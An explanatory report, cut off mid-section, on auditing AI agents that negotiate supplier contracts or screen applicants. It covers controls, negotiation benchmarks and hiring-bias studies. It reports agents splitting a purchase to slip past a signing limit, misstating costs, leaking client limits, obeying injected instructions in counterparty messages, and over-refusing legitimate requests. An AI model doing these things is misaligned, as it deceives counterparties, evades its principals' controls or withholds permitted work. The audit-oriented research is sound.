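# Auditing autonomous AI agents that negotiate contracts or make personnel decisions

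## What is being audited, and what does an audit consist of?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with few or no human approvals. Companies use such agents to agree on terms with suppliers and to screen, rank or reject job applicants. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the system, and the deployer is the company that uses it. An audit compares what an agent did, and could have done, with what the deployer and the law allow. The auditor should not be the person who runs the agent.

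### How far companies use such agents

The best public information is about purchasing. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone run AI negotiators at scale and the resulting terms are binding, according to the trade-press article *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026). The three companies have delegated different amounts of authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) says that Walmart's software agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approved the final agreement. It classes Vodafone's system as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system could accept pre-approved clauses or move prices within set limits while people kept the critical decisions. This account is a year older than the PYMNTS article, and Maersk and Vodafone may have loosened their rules since.

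Most of the numbers come from one vendor, Pactum. Its *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, an undated page for prospective customers, reports more than 50 large enterprise clients with $55 billion of spending, and over 2,500 autonomous negotiations at Honeywell alone. The $55 billion is spending that passes through Pactum's software, a much looser measure than the value of contracts the software closed by itself. In an older report, Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, Pactum claimed that Walmart had negotiated with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved 3% on average. These figures are decent evidence that companies let software conduct thousands of negotiations, but poor evidence of savings, because Pactum measured them itself. None of the figures covers agents that decide about job applicants.

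Before Pactum's AI negotiates for a customer, the customer states its targets for price, delivery, payment dates and quality, the trade-offs it would accept among them, and its red lines (Kahn, 2021, *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions*). An auditor can later compare the signed contracts with these requirements.

### The parts of an agent

The rest of this report uses two invented agents as examples. The purchasing agent may sign supplier contracts worth up to €50,000 with payment terms of 30 to 60 days. Those bounds are its authority limit, the written statement of what it may decide or sign without asking a person. The hiring agent rejects some job applicants and books interviews with the rest.

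Suppose a buyer asks the purchasing agent to renew the contract for cardboard boxes, at last year's price if possible. The agent then works roughly as follows.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together the buyer's goal, the agent's instructions and whatever its memory holds on the supplier. The instructions are standing text from the company about the agent's role and limits. The memory might contain last year's price of €44,000 and a note about two late deliveries.
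2. The harness sends all of this to the language model, which can only produce text. The model replies with a request to open last year's contract. The harness recognises the request, runs the tool that fetches the document, and returns the contents to the model as more text.
3. The model drafts an offer of €43,000 with payment after 60 days, and the harness passes it to the email tool. The supplier asks for €47,000 and 30 days. After two more rounds they meet at €45,500 and 45 days.
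4. The model requests the signing tool and supplies the price and the payment term. The harness checks both against the authority limit, finds them inside it, and runs the tool. The supplier now holds a signed contract.
5. Throughout, the harness writes a log of requests, results and messages.

Nobody at the company read anything between the goal and the signature.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, gives a similar inventory. Besides the model, instructions, memory and tools, it lists planning, logging, controls, and the protocols agents use to communicate with tools and one another. A control is a rule, check or technical limit meant to prevent or detect a failure. The controls IMDA considers most relevant to agents are restrictions on what the agent can access, guardrails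 that monitor and constrain its behaviour, and requirements for human approval.

The same limit can be implemented in different ways. The company could write "never sign for more than €50,000" into the instructions, which the model will usually follow. Or an engineer could program the harness to refuse any request to sign above that amount, whatever the model produces. The two look identical on an organisation chart or in a policy document, so an auditor has to find out which one the company has.

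IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to proceed, which depends on how detailed its instructions are and how closely people are involved. IMDA describes four levels of involvement. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, and at the third, only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions afterwards. The purchasing agent works at the fourth level for any contract within its authority limit, as does the hiring agent when it rejects an applicant, so an audit may be the first time a person reviews those decisions.

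### Internal audit and the three lines

An organisation's internal audit function examines its controls independently of the managers who run them and reports to the board. It mainly provides assurance, which is an independent conclusion, based on evidence, about whether a stated claim meets stated criteria. An example of such a claim is "The purchasing agent signed nothing outside its authority limit in 2026." Internal auditors also give advice, which does not include such a conclusion.

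Auditors usually describe who does what using the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a version published on 8 July 2026, which replaced an earlier position paper. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure and expands the guidance on accountability, independence and coordination.

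For the purchasing agent, the first line is the procurement department, which owns the risk, sets the agent's targets and operates the controls day to day. The second line is specialists in areas such as compliance, IT security and risk management, who advise, monitor and challenge procurement. In some firms they may report directly to the board, but they are still part of management. Internal audit is the third line and, unlike the first two, is separate from management. In its earlier position paper, the IIA based that separation on accountability to the board, unrestricted access to people and data, and freedom from interference. Internal auditors also do not give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for, so an audit team that helped write the hiring agent's rejection criteria should have someone else examine them.

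Management's own checks are still useful. A procurement manager who reads twenty of the agent's contracts every Friday will probably catch errors sooner than an annual audit would. But that manager chose the agent and may be responsible for meeting its savings target, so these checks are not independent.

External audit is narrower than its name suggests. An outside firm examines the company's financial statements and, for many companies listed in the United States, the controls behind them. *AS 2201*, the standard for such audits from the US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), directs the auditor to controls that could let a material misstatement into the accounts. If the purchasing agent overpays every supplier by 8% and the company records every invoice accurately, the accounts are still correct. A hiring agent's rejection of good candidates may never appear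 in them. Internal audit can examine both problems because it covers the organisation's objectives and risks generally. It can also use external auditors' definitions, which are more exact than most of those available for AI.

### Whether a control is well designed, and whether it worked

The most useful of those definitions separates the design of a control from its operation. In the PCAOB's terms, a control is badly designed if it would miss its objective even when it operates as intended. Suppose the harness check on the purchasing agent compares the contract price with 50,000 but ignores the currency. The check would work as programmed and still let through a contract for £48,000, which is worth more than €50,000.

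A deficiency in operation occurs when a sound control does not run as designed. Suppose the check does convert currencies, but an engineer switched it off for nine days in March while replacing the signing tool. An auditor who tests it in December will find it working, so the period the evidence covers matters as much as the test itself. Under AS 2201, an auditor who wants to rely on a control when examining the year's accounts needs evidence that it worked during the entire period of reliance. An opinion on the control system as of a given date requires evidence only from a sufficient period, which may be shorter than the year. The stricter test seems right for a purchasing agent, since the contracts it signed during those nine days are still in force.

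The PCAOB ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, which is never enough alone, watching the control at work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again independently. For the last of these, an auditor might recalculate whether the harness should have let through each of the year's contracts. The PCAOB's standard also recommends walkthroughs, in which the auditor follows a single transaction, such as the box contract above, from its origin to the accounts and questions staff at each important step.

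A control can count as effective despite an occasional deviation, so one bad contract is not enough to show that the control is ineffective. The auditor must also test the control itself rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. Similarly, a year without complaints from suppliers is weak evidence that the €50,000 check works, because no supplier may have asked for more.

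### Why reading the rules is not enough

Conventional software is easier to audit than human clerks. The auditor can open the program, find the line that refuses amounts above 50,000, and know how the program will treat every amount. The PCAOB therefore allows a shortcut called benchmarking. Once an auditor has tested a fully automated control, later audits need not repeat the test if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed. The auditor must periodically establish a new baseline.

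A language model has no such line to read. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and no one of them contains the rule that led it to accept 45 days from the box supplier. It may also answer the same request differently on two occasions, or change its answer when a supplier rephrases an offer. An auditor who has seen fifty sound decisions can therefore predict the next one only with some margin of error, whereas reading the conventional program once would have shown what it would decide.

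The model is much less suited to benchmarking than an ordinary automated control. The PCAOB considers a control better suited to benchmarking if the auditor can match it to a defined program, if it is stable, and if reliable records exist of when the program changed. An auditor cannot match a model's judgement to a defined program. Stability and reliable change records depend largely on the provider, which may update a hosted model during the year. The harness check is ordinary code, so an auditor can read and benchmark it like any other code. An agent therefore has some parts that suit established methods and some that do not, and a company has some choice about which limits to enforce in code and which to leave to the model.

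Auditing an agent poses difficulties that auditing a question-answering language model does not. A negotiation can run to dozens of steps, and if the model mistakes a quarterly price for an annual one at step four, the contract can be wrong even if every later step is correct. Different parties may also control different parts of the process. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces responsibility from a user to an agent, then to a skill (an add-on that extends what the agent can do), a tool and an outside service, possibly with a human approval in between. It also points out that before deployment an auditor can inspect such a system's code and configuration, but not the behaviour it will produce.

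The tools change as well. If procurement connects an agent to a new payments service in June, the agent can take more actions, even if its model and instructions are the same as when the auditor examined them in May. An agent can also call other agents as tools. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, and IMDA notes that they can take any action a person could take there, without specifically defined tools. An auditor learns little about these agents from a list of approved tools.

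People outside the company also act on the agent's decisions. A supplier who receives a signed contract may buy cardboard and schedule a production run, and an applicant who receives a rejection may accept another job. The company can correct its own database in an afternoon, but it cannot reverse the supplier's or applicant's actions on its own.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, reached when an auditor can tell whether the system followed policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. They divide this property into five dimensions, from the recording of actions to the integrity of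 the records. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

Their thesis is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability", which is hard to dispute given their definitions. If the purchasing agent's log records each signature but leaves out the payment term, and no copy of the contract survives elsewhere, even a skilled auditor with unlimited time cannot determine whether the agent stayed between 30 and 60 days. The company had to make that check possible before the contract was signed. This sense of accountability is narrow. It means being able to find out who or what was responsible, whereas a lawyer or board member who asks who is accountable usually wants to know who must pay, explain, or resign.

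An auditor's findings also depend on access. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs, and researchers disagree about how much this can establish. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's weights (the numbers set in training), internal activity and gradients (measures of how small changes in the weights would alter a result), and retrain a copy. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, internal test results and staff. An internal auditor at a deployer can normally access the company's own instructions, logs and employees, but if the model runs on a provider's servers, the provider controls access to anything beyond the model's inputs and outputs.

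## What can go wrong when an agent negotiates a contract?

A purchasing agent can sign a contract it has no authority to sign. Even within its authority, it can pay too much, reveal the company's price limit or mislead a supplier. Researchers have measured these failures mostly by letting language models bargain with one another. The researchers set both sides' limits, so they can tell how good each deal was. Auditors usually see only one side's figures, so they need another benchmark for each kind of failure.

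### Exceeding the budget or selling at a loss

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate with one another as buyers and sellers of 50 real vehicles, electronic devices and properties. They instructed each buyer to refuse any price above its budget and each seller to refuse any price below its wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so in some negotiations the correct result was no deal.

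Qwen2.5-7B did worst, exceeding its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and selling below cost 7.9% of the time. The much stronger GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini exceeded their budgets between 2% and 3% of the time. None of the nine models exceeded a budget that was at or above the retail price. These models are old by now, but the pattern is useful for choosing test cases. An auditor should give the purchasing agent some requests that it cannot fulfil within the budget.

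The harness check enforces the €50,000 limit but not a limit that exists only in the instructions, such as a €46,000 ceiling for this year's boxes. To find a breach, the auditor needs the signed contract and the limit that applied when the agent signed it.

That limit may have changed during the negotiation. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers and corrects the figure to $10,000 a few days later. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as negotiators for a simulated client, who tightened the limit partway through in 30% of the situations. Of the agreements that followed such a change, 13% satisfied only the old limit. An auditor therefore needs a dated history of each limit.

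An agent can also waste money without exceeding its budget. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across the five budget levels. Some weaker models paid more than the retail price, often after telling the seller their budget when asked. The €50,000 limit could have the same effect if the company puts it into the agent's instructions as a budget. A box contract for €49,500 would then pass every check of the agent's authority, even though last year's cost €44,000.

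Better benchmarks for the price are market indices, quotes from other suppliers and past contracts, though past contracts are weaker evidence if the agent negotiated them too. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 recent models run online shops for a simulated year and examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier. Sixteen of the models showed no clear sign of getting lower prices as the year went on. An agent that pays a steady price may be overpaying by the same amount each time.

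### Splitting one purchase into three

Suppose the warehouse asks the purchasing agent for 300 barcode scanners. A supplier quotes €420 each, or €126,000 for the order, and the harness blocks the contract because it is over the signing limit. The agent's goal is still to buy the scanners, so the model proposes three contracts for 100 scanners each and requests signatures on 3, 5 and 9 June. Each contract is worth €42,000, with payment after 45 days. The harness checks each contract against the limit separately and signs all three.

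An auditor who tested the year's contracts one at a time would find no exception. Yet the company has committed €126,000 to one supplier without a person's approval, which the limit was meant to prevent. The check operated as its engineer intended, so the deficiency is in its design. The written limit may also be at fault if it mentions only single contracts, not related purchases. If the supplier gives 5% off orders of more than 250 units, splitting the purchase also cost the company €6,300.

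Human buyers split purchases too, and *Discretion at the Margin* (2026), a study of public purchasing in Colombia, offers a model for the test. It defines a purchase's "siblings" as other purchases by the same public body, in the same product family, within 45 days. Purchases in the last 5% below a threshold were no more likely to have a sibling than purchases far below it, but they were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%. So the auditor should also match on the supplier and expect innocent matches.

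For the purchasing agent, the auditor can add up all contracts with the same supplier for the same product family within any 45-day period and list the totals above €50,000. The scanners would appear on that list, but not on a list of contracts just below the limit, because €42,000 is 16% below it. The totals should include later amendments. In Colombia, 48.9% of contracts just below the tender threshold grew through an addition after the award, compared with 44.1% of those just above it.

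Three warehouses could also have ordered 100 scanners each for their own reasons. To tell the difference, the auditor needs the original request and the refused attempt to sign for €126,000. A log that keeps only successful signatures would lack the best evidence of the split. To prevent a repeat, the company can have the harness add up related contracts before it signs. The second scanner contract would have brought the total to €84,000, and the harness would have sent it to a person.

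### Revealing the company's limit

A supplier who learns that the company would pay €50,000 has little reason to accept €45,500. Liu measured the effect of such a disclosure using a counterparty with fixed bargaining rules. Once the agent stated the worst terms its client would accept, the counterparty offered those terms and made no further concessions. Liu's rule-based reference agent normally obtained 70% of the gain available to its client, but it obtained none when Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit.

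The 17 language models disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and 16 of them disclosed it more often than they broke it. In one case, an agent asked an internet provider for a $165 credit but mentioned that it needed at least $145, and it got $145. The measured cost is close to a worst case, because language models on the other side often fail to exploit what they learn. Liu did not test the leading commercial models.

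Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 leading models and also counted indirect disclosures, such as telling a car buyer that the seller "seems pretty motivated". Nine models failed their client in at most a fifth of the test cases. Three failed in more than half, almost always by refusing legitimate requests, such as to summarise the client's own notes. Those three would have looked the safest in a test that counted only disclosures.

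A check on the signing tool does not stop an agent from disclosing confidential figures. When Liu added one to a model, the check removed nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not reduce disclosures, because it did not cover the messages. The auditor needs the full text of everything the agent sent, including attachments, and the confidential figures it had at the time. Searching the messages for those figures will find the most obvious cases.

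It will miss others, because offers alone can reveal a limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a budget of $3,000. Its offers rise in large steps and then level off near the budget, so the insurer can guess the figure. An auditor can check for this by comparing final prices with the confidential limits. If many contracts close within 1% of the limit, suppliers may have worked it out, or the company may have set its limits close to the market price.

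### Failing to end a negotiation

Zhu and colleagues counted a negotiation as deadlocked if it reached 30 rounds without an agreement or a refusal. This happened mostly to weaker buyer agents with low budgets, which kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum.

Newer models usually reach an agreement, but slowly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in agreement. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, while the perfectly rational negotiators in economic theory would take 1.25.

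More rounds are not necessarily a fault. The strongest group of models took the most rounds, 3.25, and achieved 98.9% of the possible joint gain, while the weakest group took 2.75 and achieved 91.0%. The company's concern is the harm caused by waiting. Two agents may exchange offers within seconds, but a human salesperson may take two days to answer each one, and the warehouse can run out of boxes in the meantime.

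A register of signed contracts does not include negotiations that never ended, so the auditor needs a list of every negotiation the agent opened, with the times of the first and last messages and the outcome. The auditor can judge whether a negotiation ran too long by the date the warehouse needed the goods, or by a maximum number of rounds if the company has set one. Liang and Xu recommend setting such a maximum, along with rules for passing stalled negotiations to a person.

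### Agreeing to terms that lose money

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer has information on whether demand will average 40 units or 80.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $2,500 for 60 units that sell for $60 each, and demand will average 40 units. The buyer can expect to sell about 40 for $2,400, and so lose about $100. The deal looks like a profit of $1,100 only if the buyer assumes that all 60 units will sell, for $3,600.

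Both agents had instructions to reject any contract with a negative expected profit. In the weakest group of models, at least one side accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% in the middle group and 0.0% among the flagship models. Nearly all the bad contracts came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that do not reason at length before answering. In 79% of these cases, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn.

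The paper concludes that companies using weak models need an automated profit check, and that lighter monitoring is enough for strong models. Keeping the check even with a strong model seems sensible, because it costs little and an engineer may later move routine negotiations to a smaller model to save money.

An auditor can repeat the calculation using the signed terms and the forecast the agent had at the time. For the box contract, the auditor would compare the contract quantity with the number of boxes the company then expected to use. Judging the agent by a later forecast would be unfair, since a sensible contract can turn out badly.

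### Misleading the other side, and believing it

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In some trials, one agent had both sides' limits, while the other had only a range for its opponent's limit. A judge model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation alongside the true limits and scored the informed agent's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest).

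The informed agents' average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26, on a scale where 1 means misleading but technically true. Agents also made plainly false statements. In a trial where each side knew only its own limit, a seller run by Claude Opus 4.7 misstated its costs twice and named a minimum price about $1 above its real one. The uninformed agents scored 2.25 to 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

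These scores depend on the judge. A second judge model ranked the experiments almost identically but distinguished misleading statements from lies differently, and humans checked only 20 trials. The prices do not depend on the judge. With all five models, the uninformed side got the larger share of the gain, partly because it opened with tougher offers. Misleading statements therefore did not win the informed side the larger share, and an auditor cannot tell from the price whether the agent was honest.

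Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a similar gap between outcome and conduct in an auction where bidding truthfully is the best strategy. They tested two small models in 30 trials each. The right bidder won every trial with both models. The winning bid matched the bidder's true valuation in all 30 trials with one model, but in only one trial with the other.

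Training an agent to maximise profit can make it less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own gain, it obtained better prices but its honesty score fell, by as much as 0.72 points when it was the seller. In one version, buyers paid more on average than the goods were worth to them. The researchers never rewarded deception. A company that tunes its purchasing agent on savings alone runs the same risk.

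To find false statements by its own agent, the company needs the agent's outgoing messages and the facts available to the agent at the time. If the agent told the box supplier that it had a rival offer at €41,000, the auditor should be able to find that offer. The auditor can also find false statements that the agent accepted by comparing the supplier's claims with outside evidence. For example, the auditor can check a claim that cardboard has become 12% more expensive against a price index, and a new supplier's identity against the company register.

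An agent's profits are a poor guide to how well it handles dishonest suppliers. About a quarter of the suppliers in Fan and colleagues' simulated market became fraudulent. GPT-5.6 Sol turned ¥100,000 into ¥1.43 million, more than any other model, but ranked 16th of 18 for avoiding fraud.

Some false statements target the model itself. In Liu's tests, some of the counterparty's messages contained an instruction to the agent, such as a request for the client's passport number presented as a compliance check. The models complied in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that included such an instruction. The auditor needs incoming messages exactly as they arrived, because a summary might omit the instruction.

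### Losing to a better model without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and real goods. In December 2025, the AI company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with a budget of $100, and the agents traded on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

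Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of being assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged the goods afterward. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The evidence comparing stronger and weaker models comes mainly from the two mixed markets, where the deals were simulated.

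In the two markets where Opus represented some participants and Haiku represented others, participants completed about two more deals on average when they had Opus. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one of these markets and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more. Across all 782 deals, where the median price was $12, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer for the same item. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Items were about seven percentage points more likely to sell when Opus was the seller, but this difference could have been chance. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales.

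The participants then reviewed the results of all four markets before learning how they differed. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant balanced, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Satisfaction with individual deals did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

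With only 28 people, that comparison could have missed a moderate preference for Opus. The volunteers, who worked at an AI company and traded used goods with colleagues, were also unlike professional buyers. Still, those with the weaker model got measurably worse deals and rated them just as fair as the others rated theirs. They could also compare four sets of results side by side. A procurement manager who sees only one price for boxes would probably find a bad deal harder to notice.

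An auditor therefore cannot use satisfaction surveys or a lack of complaints as evidence that an agent got good terms. The company may not notice that it overpaid, and the supplier who gained has no reason to complain. Complaints are still worth following up, because people do notice other kinds of error. For example, one participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic could detect the disadvantage because it had different models sell the same items. A company can make a similar comparison for a sample of contracts by rerunning the negotiations in simulation with another model or asking other suppliers to quote for the same goods. Quotes are stronger evidence, because a simulated supplier may accept terms that the real one would refuse.

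Buying the highest-ranked model does not guarantee a good deal. Liang and Xu found that the stronger of two OpenAI models took the larger share of the joint gain whether it bought or sold, but that capability predicted results poorly when the models came from different providers. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 21% of the joint gain when it sold to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The company will seldom find out which model a supplier uses, but it can record which model and version negotiated each of its own contracts. The auditor can then compare prices before and after each change of model.

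## What can go wrong when an agent decides about applicants and employees?

A company that suspects its purchasing agent of overpaying can ask other suppliers for quotes. It can't check its hiring agent's rejections in a comparable way, because it never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Auditors and regulators therefore mostly compare how different groups of applicants fare, which can reveal discrimination but misses many other mistakes.

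### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who advance, which for the hiring agent means getting an interview. The group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

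Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, calls this a rule of thumb. A low ratio can prompt an investigation, but the ratio alone, whether low or high, does not establish whether the employer broke the law.

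The audit's result depends heavily on which applicants the auditor counts together. Suppose the hiring agent screens applicants for both warehouse and finance jobs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) uses this pairing to explain the problem, but the numbers here are invented.

| Jobs | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
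| Warehouse | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.83 for A |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 0.67 for B |
| Both together | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 1.0 |

Group B does much worse in finance, but an auditor who pools the jobs instead of separating them finds no difference between the groups. The extra warehouse interviews don't help the people in group B who wanted a finance job.

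Small numbers cause the opposite problem. If each group had only ten finance applicants and the agent selected three from A and two from B, the ratio would also be 0.67, but the difference could easily be chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, therefore follow EEOC guidance and also require statistical significance, using the formula

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

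where s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups combined. A difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. It is about 5.2 for the finance jobs in the table and 0.5 for the version with ten applicants per group. For the warehouse jobs it is 4.5, so group A's disadvantage there is almost certainly not chance, even though the ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule.

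The impact ratio does not measure validity, which is whether the agent selects people who can do the job. An agent that chose applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.0. The ratio also does not measure individual errors. If the hiring agent misread every CV with two columns, it would reject good applicants from all groups, and the ratio might not change. An auditor can calculate the ratio only for characteristics that somebody recorded. Audits often cover sex and race but leave out disability, pregnancy and age, although age is a central issue in the US lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*.

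### Four million real applications

Most research on hiring algorithms uses invented applicants, but Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for employers. The records cover December 2018 to December 2022 and include 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in pymetrics' database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. The researchers counted scores above 0.5 as recommendations and scores below 0.5 as rejections, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to consider applicants who weren't recommended.

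Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White people and 52.5% from Black people, a ratio of 0.90. But when the researchers examined each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions with enough data (10.6%), and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). These counts are corrected for the false alarms expected from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the count for Black applicants would be 136.

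The affected positions were popular and received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people. Black women fared worse still, as 44% of their applications went to positions that had adverse impact against Black women specifically. The true totals are probably higher, because about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the study.

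Bommasani and colleagues also examined whether the same people kept getting rejected. Suppose three employers each reject 40% of applicants. If they decide independently, only 6.4% of those who apply to all three will receive three rejections (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they all use the same model, they will reject the same 40%. The pymetrics data fell between these extremes. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected from four independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, though that is only about 20 of 522 people.

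Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused each applicant's game results for 330 days, and different employers sometimes used the same model. But some applicants may have been weaker, and the researchers had no independent measure of ability. They compared their data with an earlier experiment in which 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies produced no more repeated rejection than independent decisions would. The experimenters had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which weakens the comparison.

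A simulation provides better evidence that the rejected applicants had a chance elsewhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 real applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. An applicant would have needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

An employer's own auditor could not have found this pattern, since an employer sees only its own applicants. The vendor could have.

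The percentages should not be applied to a modern hiring agent, because the data are at least four years old and pymetrics used conventional classifiers on game results, not language models reading CVs. The lesson about pooling still holds because it follows from arithmetic. Repeated rejection could also occur if many employers build their agents on the same language model, but this study does not show whether it does.

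### The audit that pymetrics passed

pymetrics was not careless about discrimination. It said that it tested every model before deployment and released only those with an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, examined this claim in the summer of 2020, in the middle of the period covered by the later study. They had access to source code, records of seven completed client projects, and the full data from one of them. They tested five things:

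- **The calculation.** The code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups.
- **Direct discrimination.** The models did not use race or sex as inputs.
- **Manipulation by a client.** The auditors tried to get a biased model past the tests by corrupting the training data, and failed.
- **Human error or malice.** Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing an untested model. However, employees had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review the work, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
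- **Missing data.** Some groups had more gaps in their game results than others, but the way pymetrics filled the gaps had little effect on the impact ratios.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed. By agreement with the company, they did not question its choice of the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not test whether the games measured anything relevant to the jobs, and they could not vouch for models that pymetrics had customised for particular clients. Most importantly, they did not audit the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

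That omission probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Before deployment, pymetrics tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players who had volunteered their race and sex. Bommasani and colleagues used the actual applicants. A model could have a ratio of 0.85 in the reference group and 0.70 among the applicants for one bank's analyst jobs, so both studies can be right. The two studies also defined passing somewhat differently. pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed the yearly checks. If it did, the checks still did not prevent adverse impact at dozens of positions, and the reason is unclear from the data.

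pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, before it saw the results, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. According to Wilson and colleagues, those four did not alter the methods or findings. The audit's limits came mainly from its scope, which the paper states clearly. A client who read only the word "passed" would have missed them. An auditor who receives a similar report about the hiring agent should ask for the impact ratios among the company's own applicants, position by position.

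### Identical CVs with different scores

The pymetrics models always gave the same score for the same game results, but software built on a language model may not. *Humanless Resources* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes a test of two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal. In early 2026, the group signed up for free trials, created ten identical vacancies for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and sent the same CV to all ten vacancies for each role.

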